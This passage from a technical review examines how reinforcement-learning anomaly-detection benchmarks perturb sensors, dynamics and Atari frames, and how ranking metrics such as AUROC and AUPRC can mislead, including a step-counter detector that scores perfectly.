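A detector can respond to correlation without measuring it directly. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, tested ARNO and ARNS with a detector that reduces each sensor's last ten readings to two numbers, their mean and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the others. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on one CartPole test. Aljaafari and colleagues note that neither number is related to time, and they leave open why the detector works and whether it merely responds to the emergence of noise.

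In the original design, noise is present from the start, so its emergence cannot explain the result, but the averaging probably can. The mean of ten independent errors has a standard deviation 32% as large as that of a single error, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. With noise of equal strength but a one-step correlation of φ = 0.95, neighbouring errors are similar and cancel much less, so the figure is 92%. The noise in the ten-step mean therefore almost triples at the onset, although individual readings are no noisier. The latest reading also tends to be closer to the previous nine. Both numbers therefore depend on correlation, although neither is an explicit measure of it.

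Mysore tested for correlation more directly by checking whether earlier readings improve the prediction of the next one. He added one-step noise to recorded trajectories and raised its coefficient from 0 to 0.9. The benefit of earlier readings rose with the coefficient in seven of the 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm and fell in eight.

Mysore attributes the falls to the first stage of his method, a flexible model that can learn the noise pattern and so remove the signal before the second stage tests for it. Another possible reason is that earlier readings are useful even when noise is independent, because a model can average them to estimate the true state. Mysore accepts this in principle but reports that the score is close to zero for independent noise. But the score cannot go below zero, so it must have started above zero in the eight combinations where it fell. A detector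 that checks only whether history improves prediction could therefore raise an alarm about ordinary noise.

### Does the correlation itself harm the agent?

In ARNO, correlated noise could be better or worse for an agent than independent noise of equal strength. If Reacher's arm receives a noisy reading of the target's position, independent errors make the arm shake around the right place, while correlated errors can hold it in the wrong place for many steps. But correlated errors change less from one step to the next, so the arm may move more smoothly.

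Harm seems more likely in ARNS, because each noise value becomes part of the state and the next one is added to it. If nothing corrected the state, the sum of ten independent displacements would have a standard deviation about 3.2 times that of one displacement, compared with about 9.2 times if the displacements had a one-step correlation of φ = 0.95. The policy would correct some of this, but it would have more to correct when the noise is correlated.

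Nasvytis and colleagues do not report the agent's reward after the onset. The closest measurements come from Mysore, who trained agents from scratch with one-step noise in their observations and compared coefficients of 0 and 0.9. The reward fell significantly in 13 of the 16 combinations. CartPole agents dropped from 500 points to 53 with one algorithm, and HalfCheetah agents dropped from 8,920 to −42 with another.

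These losses do not show that correlation itself is harmful, because the noise also got stronger as correlation increased. Mysore kept the size of ε constant, so the variance of the noise is 5.3 times higher at a coefficient of 0.9 than at 0. Mysore acknowledges that this mixes the effects of correlation and strength.

It is also unclear whether the baseline included noise. Mysore's formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 even when the coefficient is 0, but he calls this condition "clean", and some CartPole agents scored a perfect 500 in it. An agent without memory could hardly balance a pole if the errors in its angle readings were about five times the tilt that ends the episode. The baseline agents may therefore have trained without noise. If so, much of the drop in performance would come from the presence of noise rather than from a higher coefficient.

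Mysore leaves a comparison at equal variance to future work. Haider and colleagues do not expect an alarm for a change that leaves performance intact. If correlation alone turns out not to hurt performance, a detector could score high on ARNO by raising alarms that are mistakes by their standard.

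## Changed physics and faulty actuators

Some experimenters perturb the dynamics by editing a physical constant such as gravity. Others alter the action before it reaches the simulator, or overwrite the state the simulator computes. A detector receives the same kind of log in each case, so it can be hard to tell from an alarm which part of the system changed.

### Physical constants

Danesh and Fern change gravity and the agent's body separately, with ranges set for each task. The last column gives the strength of their simulated wind, which they apply through the agent's actions.

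| Task | Gravity (normally 9.8) | Body or motors | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 10 to 11 | Lengths and masses from 0.5 to 2 | 66% |
| CartPole | 9 to 11 | Length from 0 to 2, mass from 0 to 1 | 66% |
| LunarLander | 9 to 10 | Main engine power from 10 to 15, side engine power from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Ant | 9.8 to 10.5 | Motor power 1.5 | 33% |
| HalfCheetah | 9.8 to 10.5 | Motor power 0.6 | 33% |
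| Hopper | 9.8 to 10.5 | Motor power 0.65 | 33% |
| Walker2D | 9.8 to 10.5 | Motor power 0.35 | 33% |

PyBullet's default motor powers for the last four robots are 2.5, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.4. Every setting therefore weakens the motors, by 40% for Ant and by about 13% for Hopper and Walker2D. LunarLander's side engines normally have a power of 0.6, and a sampled value close to zero leaves the lander little ability to steer. That may be why changing engine power reduced the LunarLander agent's return more than any other perturbation.

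CartPole's length range also starts at zero. The pole's angular acceleration is inversely proportional to its length, so a pole a tenth the normal length accelerates ten times as fast under the same push. Sampling such a short pole could end an episode within a few steps, which is the kind of failure Danesh and Fern wanted to avoid.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro use fixed grids instead of random draws. Their CartPole grid has 18 values for each of five constants (gravity, the two masses, the pole's length and the force of the push), which makes 90 altered versions. Their grid for Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pendulum by applying torque at its pivot, is coarser but wider. It has eight values per constant, from a twentieth of the default to twenty times the default, so gravity ranges from 0.5 to 200.

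Two of the Pendulum constants limit speed (normally to 8) and torque (normally to 2). Raising a limit has an effect only when the pendulum would otherwise have reached it. For example, raising the speed limit to 160 changes nothing on steps where the pendulum would have stayed below 8. The suite keeps only versions in which the trained policy fails, so harmless changes like this should not reach the detectors.

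*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) extended these physics changes to more complex robots simulated in MuJoCo.

### Changes made through the action

Haider and colleagues use five perturbations. Three of them multiply the action by a constant, add a constant to it, or add Gaussian noise to it before the simulator receives it. The other two multiply the mass of every body part by the same factor or apply a constant outside force to one part, such as the pole in CartPole or the front foot in HalfCheetah. The minor versions change the original values by 1%, and the severe versions by up to 100%.

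An altered action counts as a dynamics perturbation because the transition function describes what follows from the action the policy chose. If the injector multiplies each action by c, the agent faces a new transition function:

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, c·a)

The simulator's physics is the same as before, but the same choice in the same state now leads somewhere else.

The wind in Danesh and Fern's suite also works this way. In tasks with discrete actions, wind blowing to the right cancels a percentage of the agent's leftward actions and reinforces the rightward ones. CartPole has no action for doing nothing, so a cancelled push presumably becomes a push of zero force. In the PyBullet tasks, the injector adds a value to the action, which Haider and colleagues call an action offset.

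This perturbation is closer to an unreliable engine than to wind, because cancelling engine commands has no effect when the lander's engines are off, whereas real wind would still move the lander.

### The size of a gravity change in CartPole

CartPole's equations are short enough to calculate how much evidence a change of gravity leaves. In OpenAI Gym's version, the pole's angular acceleration is

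θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m l θ̇² sin θ) / M] / [l (4/3 − m cos² θ / M)]

where θ is the pole's angle, θ̇ its angular velocity, g gravity and F the push on the cart. The pole's mass m is 0.1 and the total mass M is 1.1. The length l is 0.5, which Gym measures from the hinge to the middle of the pole. Each time step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the simulator multiplies θ̈ by 0.02 to get the change in angular velocity.

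Suppose the pole leans by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) and is momentarily still. The denominator is then 0.621.

- Normal gravity adds 9.8 × 0.0500 / 0.621 × 0.02, or about 0.0158 rad/s, in one step.
- With gravity raised to 11, the figure is 0.0177 rad/s, a difference of about 0.002.
- A push of 10 changes the angular velocity by (10 / 1.1) × 0.999 / 0.621 × 0.02, or about 0.29 rad/s.

The other three readings provide almost no evidence. The cart's velocity changes by less than 0.0001, and the two positions do not change on the first step because Gym updates them using the velocities from the start of the step.

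To detect the gravity change in a single step, a predictor would therefore have to estimate the effect of the push to within 1%. The same equation gives the size of other changes. In each row, the pole leans by 0.05 radians and the agent pushes the cart toward the lean.

| Change | Difference in angular velocity after one step (rad/s) |
|---|---|
| Gravity raised from 9.8 to 11 | 0.002 |
| Push 1% stronger | 0.003 |
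| Pole ten times as heavy | 0.06 |
| Pole twice as long | 0.14 |
| Gravity raised from 9.8 to 98 | 0.14 |
| Push half as strong | 0.15 |
| Push cancelled | 0.29 |
| Push in the wrong direction | 0.58 |

The highest gravity in Danesh and Fern's range therefore has less effect on this step than a push that is 1% too strong, a size of change that Haider and colleagues call minor. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's highest gravity has an effect more than 70 times as large, and it also makes the task physically harder. At a gravity of 98, a full push can no longer bring the pole back once it leans by more than about 0.09 radians, well before the 0.21 at which the episode ends.

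A less accurate predictor could still detect the smaller gravity change by combining many steps. Suppose its errors in angular velocity have a standard deviation of 0.01 rad/s and are independent from step to step. If the pole kept the same lean, the average error would shift by three standard errors after about 240 steps. But the prediction-error detectors of Danesh and Fern and of Haider and colleagues score only the size of each error, not its direction. Under the same assumptions, a detector that averaged those sizes would need more than 10,000 steps, or over 20 full episodes.

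The calculation so far assumes that the predictor receives the action. Danesh and Fern's models receive only past observations, so they also have to predict which way the policy will push. They can often learn this because the choice depends on the observation. But near the point where the policy switches from left to right, a small mistake can lead them to predict the wrong push, which causes an error of 0.58 rad/s, about 300 times the effect of the gravity change.

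### How a good policy hides the change

The effect of gravity also depends on how far the pole leans, growing from zero when it is upright to about 0.008 rad/s near the angle that ends the episode. A policy that keeps the pole close to upright therefore removes most of the evidence that gravity has changed.

The agent can keep the pole balanced under stronger gravity with little change in behaviour. To hold the pole at a lean of 0.05 radians, it must push toward the lean on about 52.7% of steps under normal gravity and 53.0% with gravity set to 11, a difference of one or two pushes over a 500-step episode. The cart and pole pass through much the same states as before, so a density detector has almost nothing to flag.

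It is therefore surprising that changed gravity reduced the return of Danesh and Fern's CartPole agent by 19%. The drop may have occurred because the policy was less robust than its perfect nominal score suggests. Danesh and Fern note that learned controllers often overfit to their training environment.

Wind requires a much larger correction. If it cancels 66% of left pushes, the agent has to command "left" on about three quarters of steps to balance the forces, and more often if the wind also strengthens right pushes. If the policy manages this, the states can still look normal, but the commands will be abnormally skewed to the left. A detector that receives both states and commands could also detect that many left pushes have no effect.

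Haider and colleagues found this pattern in their own CartPole task. Severe perturbations lowered the reward by only 2%, because the policy countered them and kept the system in familiar states. Their prediction-error detector still reached an AUROC of 0.96. It receives the policy's action and compares the actual result with the expected one, so it can detect a difference even if the policy later corrects for it.

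Haider and colleagues do not expect alarms about harmless changes. They acknowledge that a process can change drastically without affecting reward, but leave such cases out of their study. One argument for raising an alarm anyway is that an agent already compensating for one change is less able to compensate for another. If it already pushes left three quarters of the time to counter one disturbance, it can do little more to counter a second from the same side.

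### Scaled movements

*OOD-RL-Bench* perturbs the dynamics by altering the simulator's output rather than a constant in the equations. After the simulator computes the next state, the benchmark multiplies the change from the previous state by 1 + 1.5σ and writes the result back into the simulator. Mittag and colleagues describe this as a sudden change in effective mass, friction or actuator gain, such as a new payload might cause.

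The comparison with mass is loose, because a heavier lander would gain speed more slowly but its position would still change by its velocity multiplied by the time. At a severity of 0.5, the scaled lander moves 1.75 times as far as its velocity implies. A predictor could detect this mismatch from positions and velocities alone, even with the engines off. The change is closer to making the simulator's time step 75% longer while the policy still makes one decision per step.

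The method also transfers poorly to some robots. When Mittag and colleagues extended the benchmark to six environments, they excluded scaled dynamics from HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because high severities made the simulation numerically unstable. This might be because all three robots touch the ground as they move, and enlarging a leg's movement could put a foot inside the floor.

Mittag and colleagues designed a version that scales movements only when the agent gives one chosen command (firing the main engine in LunarLander). It is meant to test detectors that receive the action. The lander moves abnormally only now and then, but a model that takes the action into account makes an error every time the main engine fires.

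Because the normal steps in between also count as perturbed, even a perfect detector of the abnormal movements could get a low score. Suppose the main engine fires on a share p of the steps after the onset, and all other steps look exactly like clean ones. The detector ranks the firing steps correctly every time and the others no better than chance:

AUROC = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + p/2

The best score in Mittag and colleagues' test was 0.636, which they interpret as a sign that the perturbation is hard to detect. It could also mean that the main engine rarely fires, since the result would be 0.635 if the engine fired on 27% of steps. In practice, earlier abnormal movements also change where the lander goes, so steps when the engine is off may contain some evidence too.

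In the later study, Mittag and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting an action condition if any of five policies met it on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps. LunarLander and Ant failed this check. The researchers also reversed the scaling, so that movements shrink by a factor of 1 − 0.8σ when the condition holds. This is more like a weak engine, although it also shrinks the part of the movement that comes from gravity and existing speed.

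### Commanded and executed actions

The stuck actuator in *OOD-RL-Bench* replaces the policy's command with a held engine action. At each step after the onset, it does this with a probability equal to the severity σ, so at σ = 1 the actuator stays stuck until the episode ends. For robots with several continuous motors, the later version by Mittag and colleagues holds some motor commands at their values from before the onset, while the others follow the policy.

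For each step, the benchmark records both the *commanded* action, which the policy chose, and the *executed* action, which the simulator applied. The log's normal action column contains only the commanded action. The executed action is stored in separate metadata that the detectors do not use, because the fault would not be visible in an ordinary log.

If the actuator is stuck on the left engine and the policy commands the right engine, a prediction-error detector receives "right engine" as the action and predicts the rotation that engine would cause. The lander turns the other way, which produces a large error. If the policy commands the left engine, the command matches the executed action and the step is normal.

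The density detector, which had the best score for this fault, does not use the commands and responds only to the unusual states the lander reaches. Mittag and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that it identifies actuator faults. The score measures how easy it is to detect the fault's effects on the flight. A gust of wind or a badly balanced payload could tilt the lander in the same way and trigger the same alarm.

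The prediction-error detector is closer to the cause, since its error starts with the first wrong engine firing. But it does not compare the command with the execution either. It raises an alarm when the result differs from what it predicted for the command, which could also happen if the engine worked but the lander's mass had changed.

In CartPole, these two explanations can be impossible to separate. In the equation above, the push appears only as F/M, and the pole's mass only as m/M. Halving the push therefore has the same effect on the motion of the cart and pole as doubling both their masses. The observations and commanded actions are identical in both cases, so no detector that reads only this log could distinguish a weak actuator from a working one that has to move twice the mass. Haider and colleagues' body-mass factor multiplies all masses in this way, so in a frictionless CartPole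 a mass factor of 2 would be equivalent to an action factor of 0.5. Telling them apart would also require a measurement of the force that the actuator delivers.

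## Altered images in Atari and other pixel-based tasks

CartPole gives a detector four numbers per step, while an Atari frame has 33,600 pixels (160 by 210). In Pong, the ball takes up about eight of them. Altering those eight pixels can make the game unplayable, even though altering the whole background can leave it unaffected. This makes it harder to choose perturbations for image-based agents and to decide which alarms are false.

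### Noise, blur and pixelation in Pong

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro corrupt the Pong frames before the policy receives them. The ball and paddles still follow the same rules, so these are sensor perturbations. The corruptions come from *imagecorruptions*, a software package from research on object detection for self-driving cars. Each corruption has five levels.

| Corruption | What it does to the frame | Levels 1 to 5 |
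|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random value to each pixel | Standard deviation 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | Sets a random share of the pixels to the minimum or maximum value | 3%, 6%, 9%, 17%, 27% |
| Motion blur | Smears the frame at a random angle of up to 45 degrees | Radius 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 pixels; standard deviation 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 |
| Pixelation | Shrinks the frame and enlarges it again | Shrinks to 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 of its width and height |

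The noise values only make sense if brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On that scale, the ball is about 0.6 brighter than the background. Gaussian noise at level 5 can hide the ball in any single pixel, but averaged over the ball's eight pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.13, so the ball is still detectable. Blur and pixelation, by contrast, destroy information. If the frame shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel averages 16 old ones, so the ball loses at least half its contrast.

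The agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Both detectors tested on Pong measure how much several such estimates disagree. The ensemble gets them from separately trained networks. MC DropConnect runs one network repeatedly, each time with a different random set of connections switched off. The table gives the mean AUROC over five trials.

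| Corruption | Level | MC DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| | 4 | 0.744 | 0.731 |
| | 5 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Impulse noise | 3 | 0.691 | 0.652 |
| | 4 | 0.756 | 0.759 |
| | 5 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 0.695 | 0.897 |
| | 4 | 0.668 | 0.859 |
| | 5 | 0.665 | 0.834 |
| Pixelation | 3 | 0.589 | 0.823 |
| | 4 | 0.558 | 0.634 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro call the ensemble the best detector for Pong because it has the highest score for every type of corruption. At the weaker noise levels, though, DropConnect scored higher.

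These scores are low for such visible damage. Pong's background is a flat colour, so neighbouring pixels in a clean frame are nearly always identical. A few lines of code that count differences between neighbours would distinguish noisy frames from clean ones almost perfectly, yet at level 3 the ensemble ranks a clean frame above a noisy one in more than a third of comparisons. The Pong scores therefore measure how well the agent's own uncertainty reflects the corruption, not how hard the corruption is to detect.

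The ensemble's score for pixelation fell from 0.823 to 0.634 as the effect grew stronger, possibly because heavy pixelation leaves too little detail for the networks' outputs to differ.

Those two scores were also identical to three decimals in all five trials. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro take this as a sign of reproducibility, but pixelation involves no randomness, so it is more likely that each trial reran the same networks on the same frames. If so, the small spread is weak evidence of how a newly trained ensemble would perform.

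### Noisy frames and frames from another game

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use distance instead of disagreement. Their detector takes the features that the agent's network computes from an observation. For each action a, it estimates the average feature vector μ_a on nominal data, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. An observation with features f then gets a squared Mahalanobis distance:

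D² = (f − μ_a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_a)

This distance accounts for which combinations of feature values are normal. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both are one unit above average, D² is about 1.05. If one is one unit above average and the other is one unit below, D² is 20, although neither value is unusual by itself. If the features are Gaussian, only about one in 22,000 nominal frames would reach 20, so the experimenter can set a threshold without any perturbed examples.

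Because network features may not be Gaussian, Zhang and colleagues add a version based on conformal inference, which compares a new score with the scores of nominal data and assumes no particular distribution. Another version uses robust estimates of the mean and covariance, so that a few odd observations in the nominal data do not distort them.

The detector has to handle random noise, adversarial noise and out-of-distribution states. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the work, tested it on Atari games, and the 2024 version added classic control tasks and driving scenarios. Adversarial noise is a small change to the pixels, calculated from the network's gradients to have a large effect on the output. To create out-of-distribution states, the experimenters replaced some frames in a trajectory with frames from a different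 environment.

Müller and colleagues object to all three tests. They dismiss random noise, as they do Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, because developers can train for it. Frames from another game differ so much in objects, colours and textures that an ordinary vision model could probably pick them out. The adversarial test assumes an attacker who can both rewrite the agent's observations and compute gradients through its network, which they call unrealistic. They have a similar complaint about an earlier test that flipped the frames upside down.

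The objection to testing on frames from other games seems right if the aim is to predict performance in deployment, because a Pong agent will not receive frames from Seaquest. The test is still somewhat useful as a minimum requirement, since a detector that misses a change of game is unlikely to detect a new kind of enemy.

### Unaltered frames from human play

Bykovets and colleagues also began with pixel changes. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they replaced frames with solid black or white, covered parts of them, or added noise of up to 50, 100 or 150 brightness levels. The agents' uncertainty was mostly higher on the altered frames than on clean ones, but the results for blank and very noisy frames suggested that the uncertainty estimates were not reliable. They decided that noise did not represent well the unfamiliar states an agent meets while acting.

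Bykovets and colleagues instead used valid game states that their agents had never reached. Atari-HEAD, a dataset of recorded human play, includes advanced levels of four games they had trained agents on. Later levels of Ms. Pac-Man have a different maze. In Seaquest, the human players had collected more divers and extra lives than any of the agents had. For each game, the researchers compared 2,000 frames from the agent's play with about 2,000 of these human frames.

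This experiment tests the detection of rarely encountered states, which *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* separates from changed dynamics and which injected perturbations leave out. It has no injected perturbation and no onset. The agent does not act in the human frames, so detection delay cannot be measured.

The detectors again compare several estimates. Besides ensembles and DropConnect, they include MC Dropout, which switches off random neurons, and Masksembles, which uses a small fixed set of masks to define overlapping sub-networks within one network. Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs, the first based on disagreement about future reward (value uncertainty) and the second on disagreement about the action (policy uncertainty).

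| Detector | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| MC Dropout | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| MC DropConnect | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.51 |
| Ensemble | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.49 / 0.47 |

No detector does well on Space Invaders. Its later waves look much like the first, and the game has no maze that could change, so there may be little to detect.

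The ensemble, which led in Pong, is close to chance here, probably more because of the agents than the images. Bykovets and colleagues train with PPO, an algorithm that learns from the current policy's own recent play, and their ensemble agents never learned to play well. In Seaquest they averaged 123 points, compared with 3,899 for an ordinary agent and 3,524 for the Masksembles agent, so their results aren't evidence of whether disagreement between competent networks would reveal a new level.

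Bykovets and colleagues also scored how evenly the averaged policy spread its probability across actions. This gave AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. They had expected this, since a policy can split its probability between two actions simply because both are equally good.

The human frames come from later levels than the agent's frames, and a different player produced them. People steer to parts of the screen that the agent never visits, and the score display differs too. In Berzerk, a later level can have the same layout as an early one. A useful control would be human frames from the early levels. If these scored just as high as the later ones, the detector would be responding to the player's style rather than the new level.

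### Detectors based on world models

A world model predicts what will happen next, so it can use information that a single frame lacks. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) builds its detector on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. DreamerV2 compresses each image into a code. At every step it first predicts the code from the history alone, then recomputes it with the new image included.

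In a familiar game, the code the world model predicts for the next frame should roughly match the code for the actual frame. Suppose the Pong ball is moving up and to the right, and the next frame shows it moving down. The ball looks normal and is in a normal place, so a detector that scores single frames would miss the change, but the world model would have predicted a different code. The proposed detector tests how the new image affects the model's learned probabilities, and it derives its bound from the model without an extra setting to tune.

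This depends on how accurate the prediction is. The paper notes that DreamerV2's transition distribution can be hard to learn, and a poor prediction would also differ from the image on clean frames. Waiting for the reward to fall instead is slow, even when rewards are frequent, because the decline may have to last a while before it is noticeable.

More recently, Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, applied novelty detection to simulated robots that plan with a visual world model. The model predicts the results of each action sequence the planner proposes. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data, checks those predictions for novelty so that the planner can avoid sequences that take the world model outside its training data. Jing and Boularias report better data efficiency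 than earlier methods. This is evidence that the detector helps planning, but it doesn't show how reliably the detector would flag an altered camera image.

### Suites that test robustness

Two other collections of visual changes test how well an agent performs despite the changes, whereas a detection benchmark gives credit for raising an alarm about them. The Distracting Control Suite changes the background, colours and camera angle in simulated robot-control tasks, and HackAtari alters elements of Atari games.

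Müller and colleagues suggest that such suites would test detectors more realistically than added noise does, although they consider changes to appearance alone closer to a computer-vision problem. They leave open whether training an agent to generalise makes novelty harder to detect. This seems likely for detectors that use the agent's own features. If the network has learned to ignore backgrounds, a new background will barely change those features, and the distance D² will stay small.

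To turn a robustness suite into a detection benchmark, an experimenter would have to decide whether a detector should flag a change that does not lower the agent's performance.

### Should a harmless change raise an alarm?

Pixel differences can be a very misleading measure of how much a visual change matters. If Pong's whole screen gets brighter by 0.05, the squared differences add up to 33,600 × 0.05², or 84. If the ball disappears, they add up to 8 × 0.6², or about 2.9. The change in brightness is almost 30 times as large by this measure, even though it leaves the right action unchanged.

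One option is to flag every change. Müller and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only goal is to get from one place to another on a highway. It might ignore signs of a forest fire nearby because they are irrelevant to its task, but a detector could report the fire to an operator. The reward may omit something that people care about, so a change that is irrelevant to the task can still be harmful. Müller and colleagues accept that many anomalies are not dangerous, but point out that nobody can judge whether an anomaly is dangerous if it goes undetected.

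The other option is to flag only changes that make the agent less competent. A self-driving car's camera constantly records new scenery, and if a detector flagged all of it, the operator would learn to ignore the alarms. If each alarm also switched the car to a cautious backup policy, the car would keep changing how it drives. Haider and colleagues apply the same standard to robot control, where they expect no alarm for a minor perturbation.

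Labeling whether the policy still acts well is harder than labeling whether the image has changed. For a new background, the experimenter can render the same state with the old and new backgrounds and check whether the policy picks the same action. If it does, the change did no harm at that step. A different action doesn't necessarily mean harm, because both actions may be equally good.

The check fails when the change alters what the agent *should* do. Suppose a new kind of enemy appears in Seaquest and the policy ignores it. The action is the same with and without the enemy, so the enemy would pass the check as harmless even if it then destroyed the submarine. In such cases, the experimenter has to let the game continue and compare the returns.

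### How the labels decide what is a false alarm

Suppose an experimenter tests two detectors on 300 episodes of an Atari game. In 100 episodes nothing changes, in 100 the background changes but the agent plays as well as before, and in 100 one object changes and the agent plays badly. The invented numbers below show how many episodes contain an alarm.

| Episodes | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
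| 100 unaltered | 5 | 5 |
| 100 with a new background | 95 | 10 |
| 100 with an altered object | 40 | 80 |

The same alarms give different results under different labels. The false-alarm rates here are shares of the episodes that should contain no alarm.

| Labelling rule | A: detected | A: false alarms | B: detected | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change counts | 67.5% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
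| Only harmful changes count | 40% | 50% | 80% | 7.5% |
| Leave harmless changes out of the test | 40% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

Detector A wins under the first rule but loses badly under the second. The third rule picks the right detector for someone who cares only about harm, but it doesn't reflect A's worst property, raising an alarm at almost every new background.

The main image experiments are closest to the third rule. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only the versions of Pong in which the agent fails. Bykovets and colleagues checked by inspection that their agents could not perform well in the advanced levels. An AUROC from either experiment therefore does not measure how often the detector would flag a harmless change of scenery.

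Müller and colleagues would prefer the agent to act sensibly in a new situation and the detector to report it anyway. They suggest using domain knowledge to specify which variations are irrelevant, as developers of self-driving cars specify the weather and traffic a car must handle. A benchmark could support this by separately reporting alarms on unaltered episodes, harmless changes and harmful changes, as in the first of the two tables above, so that users can apply their own rule.

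Labels based on competence would still be valid for only one policy. An agent trained on many backgrounds may handle a new one well, while another agent fails on the same frames. An alarm on those frames would be false for the first agent and correct for the second, so the experimenter would have to measure returns and relabel the frames for every new policy.

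## Scoring every time step: ranking measures and their biases

After labelling every step as nominal or perturbed, an experimenter has to turn the detector's scores into a measure of its performance. For each perturbation, Mittag and colleagues run 20 episodes of up to 500 steps, producing about 10,000 anomaly scores per detector. Most suites first measure how well these scores rank perturbed steps above nominal ones, because this doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold.

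### Three measures on the same eight steps

Suppose an episode has four perturbed steps (P) and four nominal steps (N). Two detectors rank them from the highest anomaly score to the lowest:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | P | P | P | N | N | N | P | N |
| Detector B | P | N | P | P | P | N | N | N |

**AUROC** is the area under a curve that plots the share of perturbed steps detected against the share of nominal steps flagged, as the threshold falls. This area equals a share of pairs:

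AUROC = (pairs in which the perturbed step scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Four perturbed and four nominal steps make 16 pairs of one perturbed and one nominal step. Detector A ranks the first three perturbed steps above all four nominal steps and the last above only one, so it gets 13 pairs right. Detector B ranks the first perturbed step above all four nominal steps and each of the other three above three, so it also gets 13 right. Both detectors have an AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81.

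**The area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC) uses *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are perturbed, and *recall*, the share of perturbed steps that the detector flags. A common way to calculate the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each perturbed step. For A, the values are 1, 1, 1 and 4/7, which average 0.89. For B, they are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.80.

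**The false-positive rate at 95% detection** is the share of nominal steps flagged at the highest threshold at which the detector catches at least 95% of the perturbed steps. With only four perturbed steps, the detector must catch all four. Detector A catches the fourth at rank 7, by which point it has also flagged three of the four nominal steps, a rate of 75%. Detector B catches the fourth at rank 5 with one nominal step flagged, a rate of 25%.

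The two detectors have the same AUROC, but A has the higher AUPRC and B has the lower false-positive rate. A makes few mistakes at the top of its ranking but places one perturbed step near the bottom. B ranks one nominal step far too high but places every perturbed step near the top.

### What the measures ignore

AUROC does not depend on how rare the perturbed steps are. If every nominal step in the example appeared ten times, both detectors would still have an AUROC of 0.81, but A's AUPRC would fall to 0.78 and B's to 0.42. The lower numbers are closer to what an operator would experience with a robot that works normally for months between faults.

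AUPRC is hard to compare across tests because a detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of perturbed steps. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, where the perturbation begins at step 166 of 500, Mittag and colleagues put this share at about 0.668 when the test compares steps before and after the onset. An AUPRC of 0.67 would therefore be no better than guessing there, but impressive in a test where one step in a hundred is perturbed.

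The false-positive rate at 95% detection describes performance at only one threshold, and finding that threshold requires the scores of the perturbed steps, which nobody has before deployment. The rate also depends heavily on the few perturbed steps that are hardest to detect. If a tenth of the steps labelled "perturbed" look exactly like clean ones, and the detector scores the rest above every clean step, its AUROC is 0.95. But to reach 95% detection it must flag half of the indistinguishable steps, which means also flagging half of the clean steps. Mittag and colleagues report a similar result for the stuck actuator, where the density detector has an AUROC of 0.919 and a false-positive rate of 50.9%. The indistinguishable steps there may be those on which the held action matches the policy's command.

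None of the three measures depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a perturbation lasts 300 steps, and a detector cannot distinguish 60 of them from nominal steps but ranks the rest perfectly. The AUROC is 0.90 whether those 60 steps are scattered through the episode or are the first 60 after the onset, although in the second case any useful warning would come 60 steps late. AUROC also gives no rule for when to raise an alarm, so Nasvytis and colleagues also measure detection time.

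Danesh and Fern calculate AUROC separately for each test episode and then average the results, which can also hide the fact that a detector needs different thresholds in different episodes. Suppose a detector gives nominal steps a score of 1 and perturbed steps a score of 2 in one episode, but 11 and 12 in another, perhaps because the second episode started from a more unusual position. Its AUROC is 1.0 in both episodes, but no single threshold works for both. Pooling the steps of both episodes before ranking them would give an AUROC of 0.75.

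### A detector that only counts steps

The more serious problem is that Danesh and Fern compare perturbed steps with earlier steps of the same episode. Because the perturbation lasts until the episode ends, perturbed steps always come later than nominal ones.

A detector can get a perfect AUROC by ignoring the observations and outputting the step number. If the perturbation starts at step 200, every perturbed step scores at least 200 and every nominal step scores less, so the AUROC is 1.0. Choosing the onset at random for each episode makes no difference, because the measure compares steps only within an episode. The step counter would average 1.0 on all of Danesh and Fern's tasks, the same score that their best prediction model gets for sensor perturbations in Acrobot, LunarLander and Ant.

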